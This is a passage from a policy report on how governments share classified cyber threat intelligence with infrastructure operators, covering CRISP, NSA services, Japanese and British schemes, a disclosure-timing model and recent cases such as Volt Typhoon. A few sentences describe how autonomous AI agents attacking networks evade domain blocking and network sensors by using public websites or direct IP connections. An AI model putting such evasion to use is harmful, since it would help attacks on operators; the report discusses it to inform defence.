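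Deliveries three times a week are far too slow for an autonomous attack. If they are evenly spaced, they come 56 hours apart, so a new indicator waits 28 hours on average. If attacks begin when the indicator is ready to send and have the same constant chance of success as in the earlier examples, about 92% of those with a median time to success of three hours would succeed before the next delivery, as would 64% of those with a median of 15.4 hours. CISA's *Detection and Prevention* later described the service as "near real-time". Filters can block a match at once, but only after they have received the indicator.

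The department tried to widen the programme. By January 2021 any public or private organisation based in the United States could join, and the satellite company Viasat later became a provider alongside AT&T and Lumen, HSToday reports. CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021) lists analysis of customers' traffic in addition to detection and blocking. But few customers joined. The GAO counted about 15 participants in October 2022, less than half the number the inspector general had counted eight years earlier, though the two may have counted differently.

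CISA planned to retire the service in fiscal 2024 and has since archived its web page, *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, as outdated. It does not appear to have published a final evaluation.

Federal agencies had similar trouble with their own system for detecting and blocking intrusions. In 2016 GAO's *Information Security* found that the system was not fully meeting its objectives and that the department could not describe the value it provided. The government could require agencies to take part, so a shortage of customers does not explain the weak results.

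### CRISP

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) protects electricity companies by sending their data to government analysts. The Department of Energy developed it, and the electricity industry's ISAC (E-ISAC) manages it. The fullest recent account is the *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025), which the E-ISAC's chief executive gave to a House subcommittee.

| Step | Where it happens | Who sees the information |
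|---|---|---|
| A sensor collects data about internet traffic | The edge of the utility's office network | The utility, which keeps ownership of the data |
| Analysts compare the data with government intelligence | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington state | Laboratory staff with clearances |
| Analysts report suspicious activity | The utility | Its security staff; classified details go only to those with clearances |
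| The E-ISAC warns the rest of the industry | A secure website | More than 1,900 member and partner organisations, without the victim's name |

Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign group controls a particular server. Under Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, the department had to send the server's address to a provider with cleared staff and secure equipment. Under CRISP, the address can stay in the laboratory, where an analyst who finds it in a utility's traffic can tell the utility which machines to examine without explaining why the government suspects the server. If the laboratory has kept older traffic, the analyst can also check whether the utility contacted the server months earlier.

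A utility that receives a CRISP report learns that someone may have attacked it and can search the rest of its network, unlike the customer of a silent filter. But the utility's staff must read the report and act on it to stop the attack.

#### Coverage and cost

CRISP participants serve more than 90% of American electricity customers, according to Ball. This is far better coverage than Enhanced Cybersecurity Services ever had. But the largest of the roughly 3,000 electric utilities in the United States serve most of the population, so a programme can cover 90% of customers while leaving out most utilities.

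Utilities outside CRISP still benefit from what it finds. The E-ISAC publishes indicators from CRISP on its website with the victims' identities removed, and an automated feed can load indicators and bulletins directly into members' security software. A small utility that uses the feed could block an address even when no staff are on duty, if officials have approved the address for unclassified release. The E-ISAC also holds industry-wide calls about urgent threats, often within hours of a major event.

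E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) describes CRISP as a paid service open to electricity, oil and gas companies and the organisations that support them, but gives no price. Since 2018, the Department of Energy has helped smaller utilities join through CRISP +30, which has cost about $3 million a year. If the 30 is the number of utilities it was meant to add, the subsidy is about $100,000 a year for each. That is roughly the salary of one security analyst, who could not keep watch around the clock alone.

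If a successful attack causes a $20 million loss, as in the earlier containment example, the subsidy would pay for itself by preventing one such attack among all the subsidised utilities every six or seven years. Some of the small utilities supply remote military sites, so an attack on them could do more harm than their size suggests. Ball asked Congress for enough funding to continue and expand the subsidy.

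The programme also depends on utilities trusting the E-ISAC with their data. The E-ISAC belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which enforces security rules and can have utilities fined for breaking them. To reassure utilities, the corporation keeps the E-ISAC separate from its enforcement staff, and the E-ISAC does not disclose a utility's confidential information without its consent. Ball said the lapse of the 2015 information-sharing act had no immediate effect on the E-ISAC's own operations.

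#### What CRISP has detected

The best publicly known result concerns Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that hides in American infrastructure, apparently to prepare for later sabotage. CRISP analysts began reporting on the group to the Department of Energy and participating utilities in October 2022, about seven months before Microsoft and the government warned the public in May 2023. Those utilities could therefore start looking for intruders before operators outside the programme knew what signs to check for.

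This is impressive because Volt Typhoon is hard to detect. It connects through hijacked home and office routers and uses a victim's ordinary administrative tools instead of obvious malware. But the group had been active since mid-2021, more than a year before the first CRISP report. Ball also did not say how many utilities found an intruder because of the reports, or how many false alarms they investigated.

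CRISP's early reports on Volt Typhoon did not protect every utility. In November 2023 the FBI told the small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, about a breach. The security firm Dragos found that Volt Typhoon had been in the network for more than 300 days, so the group got in after CRISP analysts had begun reporting on it. A programme can warn the utilities that serve most of the industry's customers and still miss the small ones that most need help.

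CRISP monitors office networks, so it would normally miss an attacker's movements inside an industrial control system. Sensors at the edge of the network may also miss movement between office computers. These sensors are most useful when attackers connect to systems outside the network, as AI agents often must to reach their model. But if that model belongs to a large commercial provider, the connection may look like an employee using an AI assistant.

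Ball described CRISP's reports as timely but did not say how many hours pass between suspicious traffic and a report. Seven months' warning is very useful against a group that waits for years, but it does not show that CRISP could warn a utility during a three-hour attack. No cyberattack has yet caused a power cut in North America, but this cannot be attributed to CRISP, because the same was true before the programme existed and is true of utilities that never joined.

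No independent evaluation of CRISP's results appears to be public. CRISP's manager has good access to the evidence but also wants Congress to fund the programme. Even so, Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider the design promising enough to recommend that governments study a similar system for detecting AI agents.

### Seating analysts together

Some threats are too complicated to reduce to a list of addresses. A government analyst may know that a foreign group is studying a particular type of transformer, while an engineer knows which substations use it and what would happen if it failed. In December 2019 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, recommended a Critical Infrastructure Command Center where government intelligence staff and company experts would work side by side. They would exchange and process classified and commercial data in real time, according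 to the council's *Actionable Cyber Intelligence* (2023).

The energy industry has something close to the all-sector centre, which the government has not built. The Energy Threat Analysis Center, a Department of Energy pilot, brings together electricity companies, government agencies and the national laboratories. Its members meet regularly, in classified and unclassified settings, and have worked on Russia's war in Ukraine, weaknesses in suppliers' products and flaws in industrial equipment. Ball said the companies also explain the industry to the intelligence agencies. This could help an agency see that a device that looks minor controls something important.

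The centre is meant to send its findings to CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which would pass them to other sectors. Proposed budget cuts could weaken that link. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA's proposed 2027 budget would cut about $29 million from the collaborative and a related data project, although CISA expects cheaper contracts to make up the difference. CISA also proposed a 75% cut to CyberSentry, under which it monitors the networks of operators that volunteer for intrusion detection. In December 2025 Ball asked Congress to authorise the energy centre in law, which would give it a firmer legal basis than it has as a pilot.

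#### The banks' centre

Eight large American banks founded the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center in 2016 to study attacks that could endanger the whole financial system. In 2020 it became the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk and admitted energy companies. Its members fund it, and their analysts work with government staff on the systems whose failure would do the most damage.

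Under Project Indigo, which the news site CyberScoop revealed in 2018, the centre also gave the US military's Cyber Command data on suspected state hackers, after removing details that could identify the banks. Cyber Command can act against an attacker's computers abroad, whereas a bank can block the attacker only at the edge of its own network. Cyber Command can also learn from the banks which foreign groups are becoming active.

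A large bank can spare an analyst for such work and pay for the clearance, but the thousands of small banks and credit unions cannot, so they rely on whatever the centre and the financial industry's ISAC are allowed to pass on. Neither the banks' centre nor the energy centre has published figures on attacks prevented or time saved, and no independent evaluation of either appears to exist. Members keep paying for the banks' centre, which suggests that they find it useful, though they may also value the access to officials.

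These shared offices, like a national operations centre, would speed up the response to a fast attack only if people with authority were already on duty. They could still help before an attack, because analysts who work together can agree on how to word a warning and which companies to call.

### The NSA's centre for defence contractors

The NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020, in an unclassified building outside its main campus, so that company staff could visit without a clearance. NSA analysts try to turn what they know into unclassified leads. They exchange these with defence contractors and with the security, cloud and internet companies whose products protect many other organisations.

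The centre also offers contractors free services, the best known of which screens domain name lookups. When an employee clicks on a link, or malicious software tries to contact its controllers, the computer first requests the internet address behind the domain name from a name server. The service does not return the address if the name is on its list of malicious domains. A contractor can start using it by changing a setting, without installing sealed equipment.

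In 2020 the NSA tested this service with a group of contractors through a commercial provider. MeriTalk reported that Anne Neuberger, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, cited an internal analysis that such a service could hinder 92% of malware attacks. That figure was an estimate of how much malware depends on domain names, not of how many attacks the pilot prevented. The NSA later said the pilot had checked more than four billion requests over six months and blocked millions of connections to malicious domains. One infected computer can make thousands of requests, so the blocked connections could represent far fewer attacks.

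Domain blocking is fast enough to interrupt an autonomous attack, but AI agents can avoid it by communicating through ordinary public websites, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. An agent can also connect directly to an IP address, which requires no domain name lookup.

Small contractors probably gain the most, since many have no security team and the services are free. But the NSA estimates that the defence industry has more than 100,000 companies, so even 1,000 participants would be only about 1% of it. A water utility without defence work does not qualify for the free services, although it may benefit indirectly if its security supplier receives a lead from the centre.

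The centre has since added automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a contractor's network and reports the weaknesses it finds. These tests may be more useful against AI agents than any list of domains, because agents are good at finding the neglected systems that they reveal. The NSA publishes counts of participants and blocked connections, but no independent evaluation appears to have compared participants with similar companies outside the centre.

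### Japan's law and its council of operators

Japan has written the exchange into law. On 16 May 2025 its parliament passed legislation on "active cyber defence", which lets the government collect some communications data and lets police and the armed forces disable computers used in serious attacks. The law also requires operators to tell the government about their important computer systems and to report intrusions. It applies to more than 200 companies that the government has designated in 15 sectors, including electricity, water, finance and railways.

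The government will share threat intelligence with operators through a new council. Ministries, operators that agree to take part, and suppliers of important systems can join. Members must keep what they learn secret and can face criminal penalties for leaking it. They must also provide information when the council needs it to prevent damage, so the law requires more of them than most American programmes do.

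Japan's government will draw part of its intelligence from internet traffic that crosses the country's borders. Software will select technical data, such as internet addresses and commands, and discard the rest before any official sees it. An independent commission will supervise the collection because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. The government can then compare the data with operators' reports and warn those at risk.

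Some of that intelligence will be too sensitive even for a council bound to secrecy. A separate law lets the government clear company employees to receive important economic security information. It took effect on the day parliament passed the cyber legislation. Officials investigate employees only with their consent, and the company needs suitable facilities to protect the information. Anyone who leaks it can go to prison for up to five years. Before this law, Japan's clearance system mainly covered officials and defence contractors, which made it hard to brief a power company.

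Compulsory reports should give Japan's government a much fuller picture than CISA gets from voluntary ones. But a company that fears punishment for a leak may share an indicator with only a few senior people, leaving out the engineer who manages the firewall. Small operators below the designation threshold may also see little benefit.

The law takes effect in stages, with full operation planned for 2027, so there are no results yet. An evaluation should check whether operators receive warnings in time as well as how many reports they file, because reporting alone does not protect anyone.

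### Britain's secondments

Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, so its staff can see secret intelligence without asking another organisation to share it. Since 2017, its Industry 100 scheme has brought in company employees part-time, often between one day a week and one day a month. They need security clearance, and their employers keep paying their salaries.

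Knowledge flows mostly towards the government. A bank's engineer can tell the NCSC whether a draft warning makes sense, which steps a bank could take within an hour, and what else those steps might break. This feedback addresses American operators' complaint that federal warnings are vague. The engineer also learns how the agency thinks about threats, but cannot share secret details with uncleared colleagues.

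The scheme costs taxpayers little and could improve warnings that reach thousands of organisations. But it favours large employers, because a small water company can rarely do without its only security specialist for a day a week. Part-time staff are also unlikely to be in the office when an attack begins. The NCSC has publicised secondees' good experiences, but no independent evaluation appears to show that their work has shortened or prevented an attack.

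Britain has a separate free service for fast warnings, called Early Warning. An organisation registers its internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC tells it if they appear in reports of malicious activity. Some of these reports come from sources that companies cannot buy. The service resembles CRISP without a sensor, since the NCSC checks the organisation's details against secret data and sends back only an alert. It is far cheaper to join than CRISP, but the NCSC can match only activity that its sources have detected, whereas a CRISP analyst can search the utility's own traffic.

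### Which designs work best?

| Design | Speed | Reach | How it protects secrets | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence pilot and Enhanced Cybersecurity Services | Immediate blocking, but new indicators only three times a week in 2014 | 40 organisations in 2014, about 15 in 2022 | Indicators stay with approved providers | Reportedly two new detections out of 52; later effect unknown |
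| CRISP | No published figure | Suppliers of over 90% of US electricity customers | Secret indicators can stay with cleared analysts | Volt Typhoon reports seven months early, according to the programme's manager |
| Energy and banking centres | Depends on meetings and staff on duty | Mostly large companies | Clearances | No published measurements |
| NSA centre | Immediate domain blocking | Defence contractors, and others through security suppliers | The NSA releases unclassified leads | The NSA's own counts |
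| Japan's council | Not yet known | More than 200 designated operators | Secrecy duties, clearances and criminal penalties | Too early |
| Britain's secondments | Slow | Mostly large employers, though better warnings reach others | Clearances | No published measurements |

CRISP looks like the best of these designs for operators because it reaches so many customers without giving them secret indicators, but its lead over Enhanced Cybersecurity Services may be smaller than it appears. Outsiders tested the older programme and found that much of its data was available elsewhere. Nobody has published the same test for CRISP, and some of its reports might also repeat what utilities could buy from a security company.

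The Department of Energy could publish how many CRISP reports in a year led a utility to an intrusion it had missed, and the median time from suspicious traffic to the utility's first action. These figures would show much about how well CRISP works without revealing any secret indicators, and an outside auditor with security clearances could check them. If the median time is measured in days, CRISP is a good defence against slow espionage but will need automatic alerts before it can help much against an attack that finishes overnight.

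## What secrecy protects and what it costs

Governments have lost good sources by publishing what they learned from them. In May 1927 Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, read decoded Soviet telegrams to Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government switched to a code that British codebreakers could not break, and they lost access to most of its diplomatic traffic for years.

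In the Second World War, when decoded messages gave the position of an enemy supply ship, the Allies often sent a reconnaissance plane to "find" it before attacking, so that the crew would think the plane had given them away. An agency that wants to warn a water utility about an attacker's server also needs to hide how it learned of the server, and may have only hours to work out how.

### What release can cost

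Losing the source is usually the most serious harm from disclosure, because a source that reveals one of an attacking group's servers may also reveal the group's next targets and who gives its orders.

Sharing intelligence can also alert the attackers, even when it doesn't expose the source. They may notice that utilities have blocked their server, move to another and delete their traces. A group that meant to wait inside a network for years may decide to strike before it loses access. AI agents probably make this worse, because they can set up new servers and rewrite their tools in minutes.

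Other attackers can copy a method from a detailed description of it. Releasing a software fix carries a similar risk, since attackers can compare the repaired program with the old version to find the flaw. AI models can do this quickly, which leaves operators less time to install the fix.

Some intelligence comes from partners, who may share less if their secrets appear in someone else's advisory. In December 2026 Britain's NCSC confirmed that its American partner had told it through classified channels about new weaknesses in encryption. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, replied that those questions were "for NSA".

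### What secrecy can cost

Secrecy leaves some operators without a warning they could have used, and the GAO's interviews suggest this is a common complaint. It also forces operators to take advice on trust. A utility that cannot see the evidence has trouble judging whether the advice applies to its machines or how urgent it is, and it cannot tell when the intelligence is poor. If the press had not reported on the defence industry pilot, outsiders would not know how little the NSA's signatures added.

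Secrecy hurts large companies less because they can employ people with security clearances and have contacts in government. In December 2026, American agencies warned about encryption without saying which methods were affected. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet company, said the company had received a briefing, but most water utilities had only the public statements.

The public also has trouble holding officials responsible for wrongly keeping a secret. If an agency withholds a warning and the attack succeeds, the victim may never learn that the agency could have warned them. But an official who exposes a source can expect an investigation, so even conscientious officials have a personal reason to withhold information in doubtful cases.

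### A model of when to release

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, give a formula for when an attacker should use a secret way into a target's computers. Using it now may lead the target to close it, but if the attacker waits, someone may find and repair the weakness first. The attacker's best policy is to wait until the stakes reach some threshold. An intelligence agency can apply the same reasoning to deciding when to release what it has learned from a source.

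| Symbol | Meaning for an agency that may release intelligence |
|---|---|
| s | The stakes this year, meaning the harm that a release would prevent |
| T | The threshold: the agency releases if s is at least T |
| Pr(s ≥ T) | The probability that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year |
| G(T) | The average benefit of a release, given that the stakes have reached the threshold |
| w | The discount factor: how much a benefit next year is worth today |
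| S | Stealth: the probability that the source survives the year if the agency releases |
| P | Persistence: the probability that the source survives the year if the agency stays silent |
| V | The expected value of the source, now and in future |

The formula is

V = Pr(s ≥ T)·(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))·wPV

The first part covers the years in which the agency releases. It gains G(T) and keeps the source with probability S. In the other years it gains nothing and keeps the source with probability P. Solving for V gives

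V = Pr(s ≥ T)·G(T) ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)·w(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, w is 0.9, and a source survives a release with probability 0.2. The table compares a durable source (P = 0.9) with a fragile one (P = 0.5).

| Release when the stakes are at least | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 4.66 | **4.30** |
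| 3 | 4.92 | 4.11 |
| 4 | **4.95** | 3.65 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 3.39 | 1.68 |

The best threshold is 4 for the durable source and 2 for the fragile one. Each is only slightly better than the next-best threshold, so an agency that released the durable source's intelligence at 3 would lose almost nothing. If it waited for a 6, it would lose nearly a third of the durable source's value, or about 60% of the fragile source's.

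Releasing intelligence makes the source less likely to survive, so the agency gives up future value equal to w(P − S)V. This loss is 3.12 for the durable source and 1.16 for the fragile one, and the agency should release whenever the stakes are higher than the loss. If P falls below about 0.46, the loss drops below 1 and the agency should always release.

#### When attackers change their methods quickly

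Agencies should generally release intelligence sooner if attackers change their methods quickly, because the sources behind it won't last long anyway. For example, a group whose AI agents rebuild its systems every week might cut off the NSA's access by accident, so secrecy would protect little.

However, a source can outlast the indicators it provides. The group could use a new server every hour while its members keep chatting through an account that the NSA can read. P would remain high even though each address soon became worthless. Officials should therefore estimate how long the source will last instead of assuming that it will expire as quickly as the latest address.

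Old addresses are also less useful to operators. If this reduces the benefit of every release in the same proportion, the threshold in the model stays the same, because the source becomes less valuable too. The threshold does change if the source has other uses.

#### Where the model fails

The formula gives a source no value in years when the agency stays silent, but a real source still informs diplomats, generals and other analysts in those years, which is often why the agency wants to protect it. The formula also assumes one decision a year and fixed chances of survival. The next table shows how relaxing each assumption separately changes the best threshold. Thresholds range from level 1 to level 6, the most serious.

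| Change to the example | Best threshold if P = 0.9 | Best threshold if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Careful wording raises S to 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
| The source is also worth 1 a year for other government work | 5 | 2 |
| The same, but the agency counts only half of the operators' benefit | 6 | 2 |
| Stakes double at each level (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32) | 5 | 3 |
| A new threat arrives every week instead of every year | 6 | 6 |

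The last row is the hardest to fit to a simple rule. A source with an even chance of lasting a year has a 98.7% chance of lasting a week, so if serious threats arrive weekly, the agency can reasonably wait for the worst one. But if the source has only an even chance of lasting a week, the best threshold falls back to 2. The decision therefore depends on whether the source is likely to last until a more serious threat arrives.

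Officials also have to guess the numbers, because they rarely know how much harm a warning would prevent. An attack by AI agents may finish before they agree on an estimate. Operators bear most of the harm from withholding a warning, while the agency bears most of the harm from releasing it, so an agency deciding alone will tend to set the threshold too high. In the example, counting only half of the operators' benefit raises the threshold from 5 to 6.

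The formula is most useful for showing which facts matter. Axelrod and Iliev also warn defenders not to judge their weakness by what they see in quiet times, because an attacker may be saving its best methods for a crisis.

### Volt Typhoon

American officials believe that Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state group that CRISP reported to utilities in October 2022, is waiting for such a crisis. On 24 May 2023, Microsoft and the American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand governments publicly exposed the group. The governments' advisory listed commands the group had typed on victims' machines and explained how to look for them.

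The way the agencies released the advisory probably protected their sources. Microsoft published its own findings on the same day, so China could not tell how much the governments had learned from the company's customers and how much from spying. Microsoft's report served as cover, like the wartime reconnaissance plane. The advisory also focused on TTPs, which stay useful for longer than addresses. In the model's terms, both choices raised S while keeping most of the benefit.

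Exposing the group helped defenders find more intrusions. In February 2024 the agencies reported that it had compromised communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases for at least five years. The earlier secrecy therefore left operators unwarned for a long time, although nobody outside government knows how long the agencies had known about the intrusions. CRISP's participants had a seven-month lead, which helped them but put other operators at a disadvantage.

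The publicity did not drive away the group, which kept trying to rebuild its network of hijacked routers after the FBI's clean-up. The advisory also did not reach every victim. The utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned of its intruders from the FBI six months after the advisory appeared. When a public warning concerns a stealthy group, someone may also need to call small operators directly.

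On the public evidence, the release was worthwhile. It could have come sooner if the agencies already had enough to publish, but the date they reached that point is secret, as is any source they lost. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the agencies chose the right moment.

### The early leak of the PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026 its maintainers were preparing fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run commands on a web server without a password. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked a day before the planned announcement. The fixes came out on 21 October.

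Developers normally keep such a flaw secret until a fix is ready, because early release helps attackers at once, while defenders can only switch services off or watch them more closely. Here the secrecy had apparently failed before the leak, since Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes. Arghire (2026) adds in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. The fixes may have shown some attackers where to look, but programs that exploited the flaws were also circulating by then.

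Many organisations responded quickly once the flaws were public. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Red Hat were among the suppliers that published advice (Kovacs, 2026, *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). Governments urged everyone to install the fixes immediately.

Operators spent much of the first day on basic questions. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed version and how to tell that it had arrived. They could have answered these questions beforehand without knowing anything about the flaws.

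In October 2022, the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, announced a critical fix a week before releasing it. They said which versions it affected but did not describe the flaw. Companies used the week to find their affected machines. A week may now be too long, because attackers could use AI agents to find the flaw before the fix is released. A day or two of notice would still let operators list the affected machines and put staff on duty.

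An agency with secret knowledge of a coming attack could similarly tell operators what to prepare before telling them why. Once attackers are using a flaw, however, secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning about it. Amazon's observation on 17 October would have justified warning operators that day, if anyone had recognised what it was.

### The restricted cryptography findings

While testing unreleased models in the second half of 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the two companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

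Three days earlier, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office had publicly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the owners of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. None of the agencies named the affected encryption methods.

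The NSA's guidance did tell organisations to find and remove several cryptographic methods that it does not approve for government use. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* that some of these methods secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies. The guidance does not describe these methods as broken, and it suggests that larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, may work as a stopgap.

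#### What readers worked out from the guidance

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) the same day. He compared the guidance with the NSA's usual recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Browsers and websites use these curves to agree on secret keys and to prove who they are. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, later reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken.

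Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, observes that people read the NSA's statement to mean that all cryptography is broken, that everything is fine, or that it depends. Garrett also points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so an algorithm missing from its list is not necessarily insecure. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. A utility that followed this advice might rush to replace the RSA keys that the NSA suggested as a stopgap.

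*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged while the shares of security companies soared. The uncertainty could also lead to a hurried upgrade, which is what most worries Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that such an upgrade costs more than a planned one and can itself take important systems down. As he understands it, the outside experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, so they could not correct mistaken guesses.

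#### Was the secrecy justified?

The case for withholding the attack methods is strong. The main danger of publishing them is that someone would copy the attack. Nobody can replace the encryption in millions of devices within a week, and publication would give criminals a working method long before most operators had finished. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, but that could change if the details came out. Publication would not expose an informant or a tapped channel, because the labs did not learn of the weaknesses by spying.

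Withholding the names of the affected methods is harder to justify. Defenders need the names to decide what to replace first, and Valsorda had published a plausible list within hours. Official confirmation would still have helped attackers choose where to direct their computers. But two companies had separately found weaknesses in a few months, so other capable laboratories may well find them soon. The model's P is therefore probably low, which favours releasing the names early.

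Without names, operators can still learn from how the best-informed companies behave. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Britain has kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. These dates suggest that operators should start now without rushing to replace everything.

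A utility could begin by listing the encryption each system uses and requiring post-quantum methods in new contracts. Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, and the NSA warned that some hardware bought without such protection may later need replacing. Information with long-term value deserves priority, because adversaries can store encrypted traffic today and read it once they can break the encryption.

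The government also needed someone independent to vouch for its advice. Anthropic had shown its separate research on post-quantum methods to a panel of outside cryptographers before publishing it on 30 November, so the panel could then tell the public that the attack was not a practical threat. CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* describes a new group of 21 cryptographers who will advise on such cases. A panel like this could check the restricted findings in confidence and publish a judgement on their severity, but only if its members are free to disagree with the government publicly.

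### How the US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw

Government agencies find software flaws too, and sometimes keep them secret to break into foreign computers. Agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to keep secret and which to report to the software's maker. "Equities" are the different agencies' interests in the decision. The White House published the current rules in November 2017.

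| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| An agency submits a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known; the NSA runs the secretariat | As soon as practicable |
| The secretariat tells the other agencies | One business day |
| Agencies with an interest agree or object to the recommendation | Five business days |
| Agencies that disagree try to reach a consensus | Seven business days |
| The Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary | Monthly meetings, or sooner if urgent |
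| The government tells the maker, if the board chose disclosure | Seven business days, when possible |
| The board reconsiders a flaw it chose to keep | Every year |

The board includes intelligence agencies, the Department of Defense and civilian departments such as Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. It considers how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and how useful it is for spying or law enforcement.

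Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after thieves had taken EternalBlue, the tool that exploited the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, the thieves published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world. The attack disrupted many British hospitals, which had not installed the fix.

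#### Criticisms of the process

The process has important gaps. Agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can keep a flaw out of the review. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to unlock an iPhone and then said it could not submit the flaw because it had not bought the technical details. Soghoian argues that the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. It was designed for faults in particular products, and no single maker can fix a mathematical weakness.

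The public figures are also limited. In its first published count, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years. It did not say how many it kept secret, so the figures don't show whether the board usually favours disclosure.

Keeping flaws secret used to be safer. Axelrod and Iliev cite research showing that outsiders independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5% of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years. If a secret flaw is equally likely to survive each year, P is above 0.98. AI models now find flaws in bulk, so rediscovery must be much more common. In the example above, a fall in P from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the best threshold from 4 to 2. A yearly review could also let the government keep a flaw long after its rivals had found it.

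The same reasoning applies to hostile governments. They have less reason to save stockpiled flaws for a crisis if those flaws are less likely to remain usable. Axelrod and Iliev predict that faster discovery will lead to earlier use. Operators could therefore face more attacks that exploit unknown flaws in the short term, even if each flaw is less useful to its holder.

Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process for deciding which software flaws to keep secret as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, now wants to change it. In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) argues that the process is outdated because AI will soon find so many flaws. A sensible change would be to disclose each flaw automatically after about three months unless the board votes again to keep it secret. The board could also test whether publicly available AI models can find the flaw, and disclose it immediately if they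 can. Intelligence agencies would lose some useful access, but much of it probably wouldn't have lasted anyway.

In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a separate effort to speed up the discovery, ranking and repair of flaws found by AI, according to *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Companies will be more willing to contribute if the government promises never to use their reports for its own hacking.

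### Wider access or faster declassification?

In 2018, Knake proposed a classified network, modelled on the Pentagon's network for defence contractors, that would let more companies see secret intelligence without making it public. Knake also recommended appointing a senior intelligence official for critical infrastructure to make sure that agencies collected intelligence that companies needed. Under the proposal, Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security charge companies for clearances and keep the money, so that hundreds of new applicants would not strain its budget.

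This would meet a need in banking and electricity, where a few companies serve most customers. Staff could ask questions and see the evidence behind a warning, and they might also help one another. In an article on information sharing, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Pentagon's network was valuable mainly because its members collaborated, although its creators had expected the benefit to come from the secrets. A secure but unclassified network could allow some of that collaboration without requiring clearances.

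Companies probably cannot build a classified network by themselves. Knake, in *Could the Private Sector Build Its Own Classified Information Sharing Network?*, concludes that the government would have to be involved even if companies were eager to build one. Rivals could also accuse the United States of spying to help its own companies, which it has long argued states should not do. Knake would limit the intelligence shared to threats against infrastructure.

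Sharing classified intelligence with more people increases the risk of leaks. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Air National Guard, who had posted Pentagon intelligence reports in an online chat group. He had a clearance and had passed the usual checks. Charging fees for clearances would also widen the gap between large and small companies, since a rural utility is unlikely to pay for a clearance that only one employee can use.

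Faster declassification helps every operator, including those with no cleared staff, and lets outside experts check the advice. But if an agency wrongly declassifies a secret, it cannot undo the mistake once attackers have read it.

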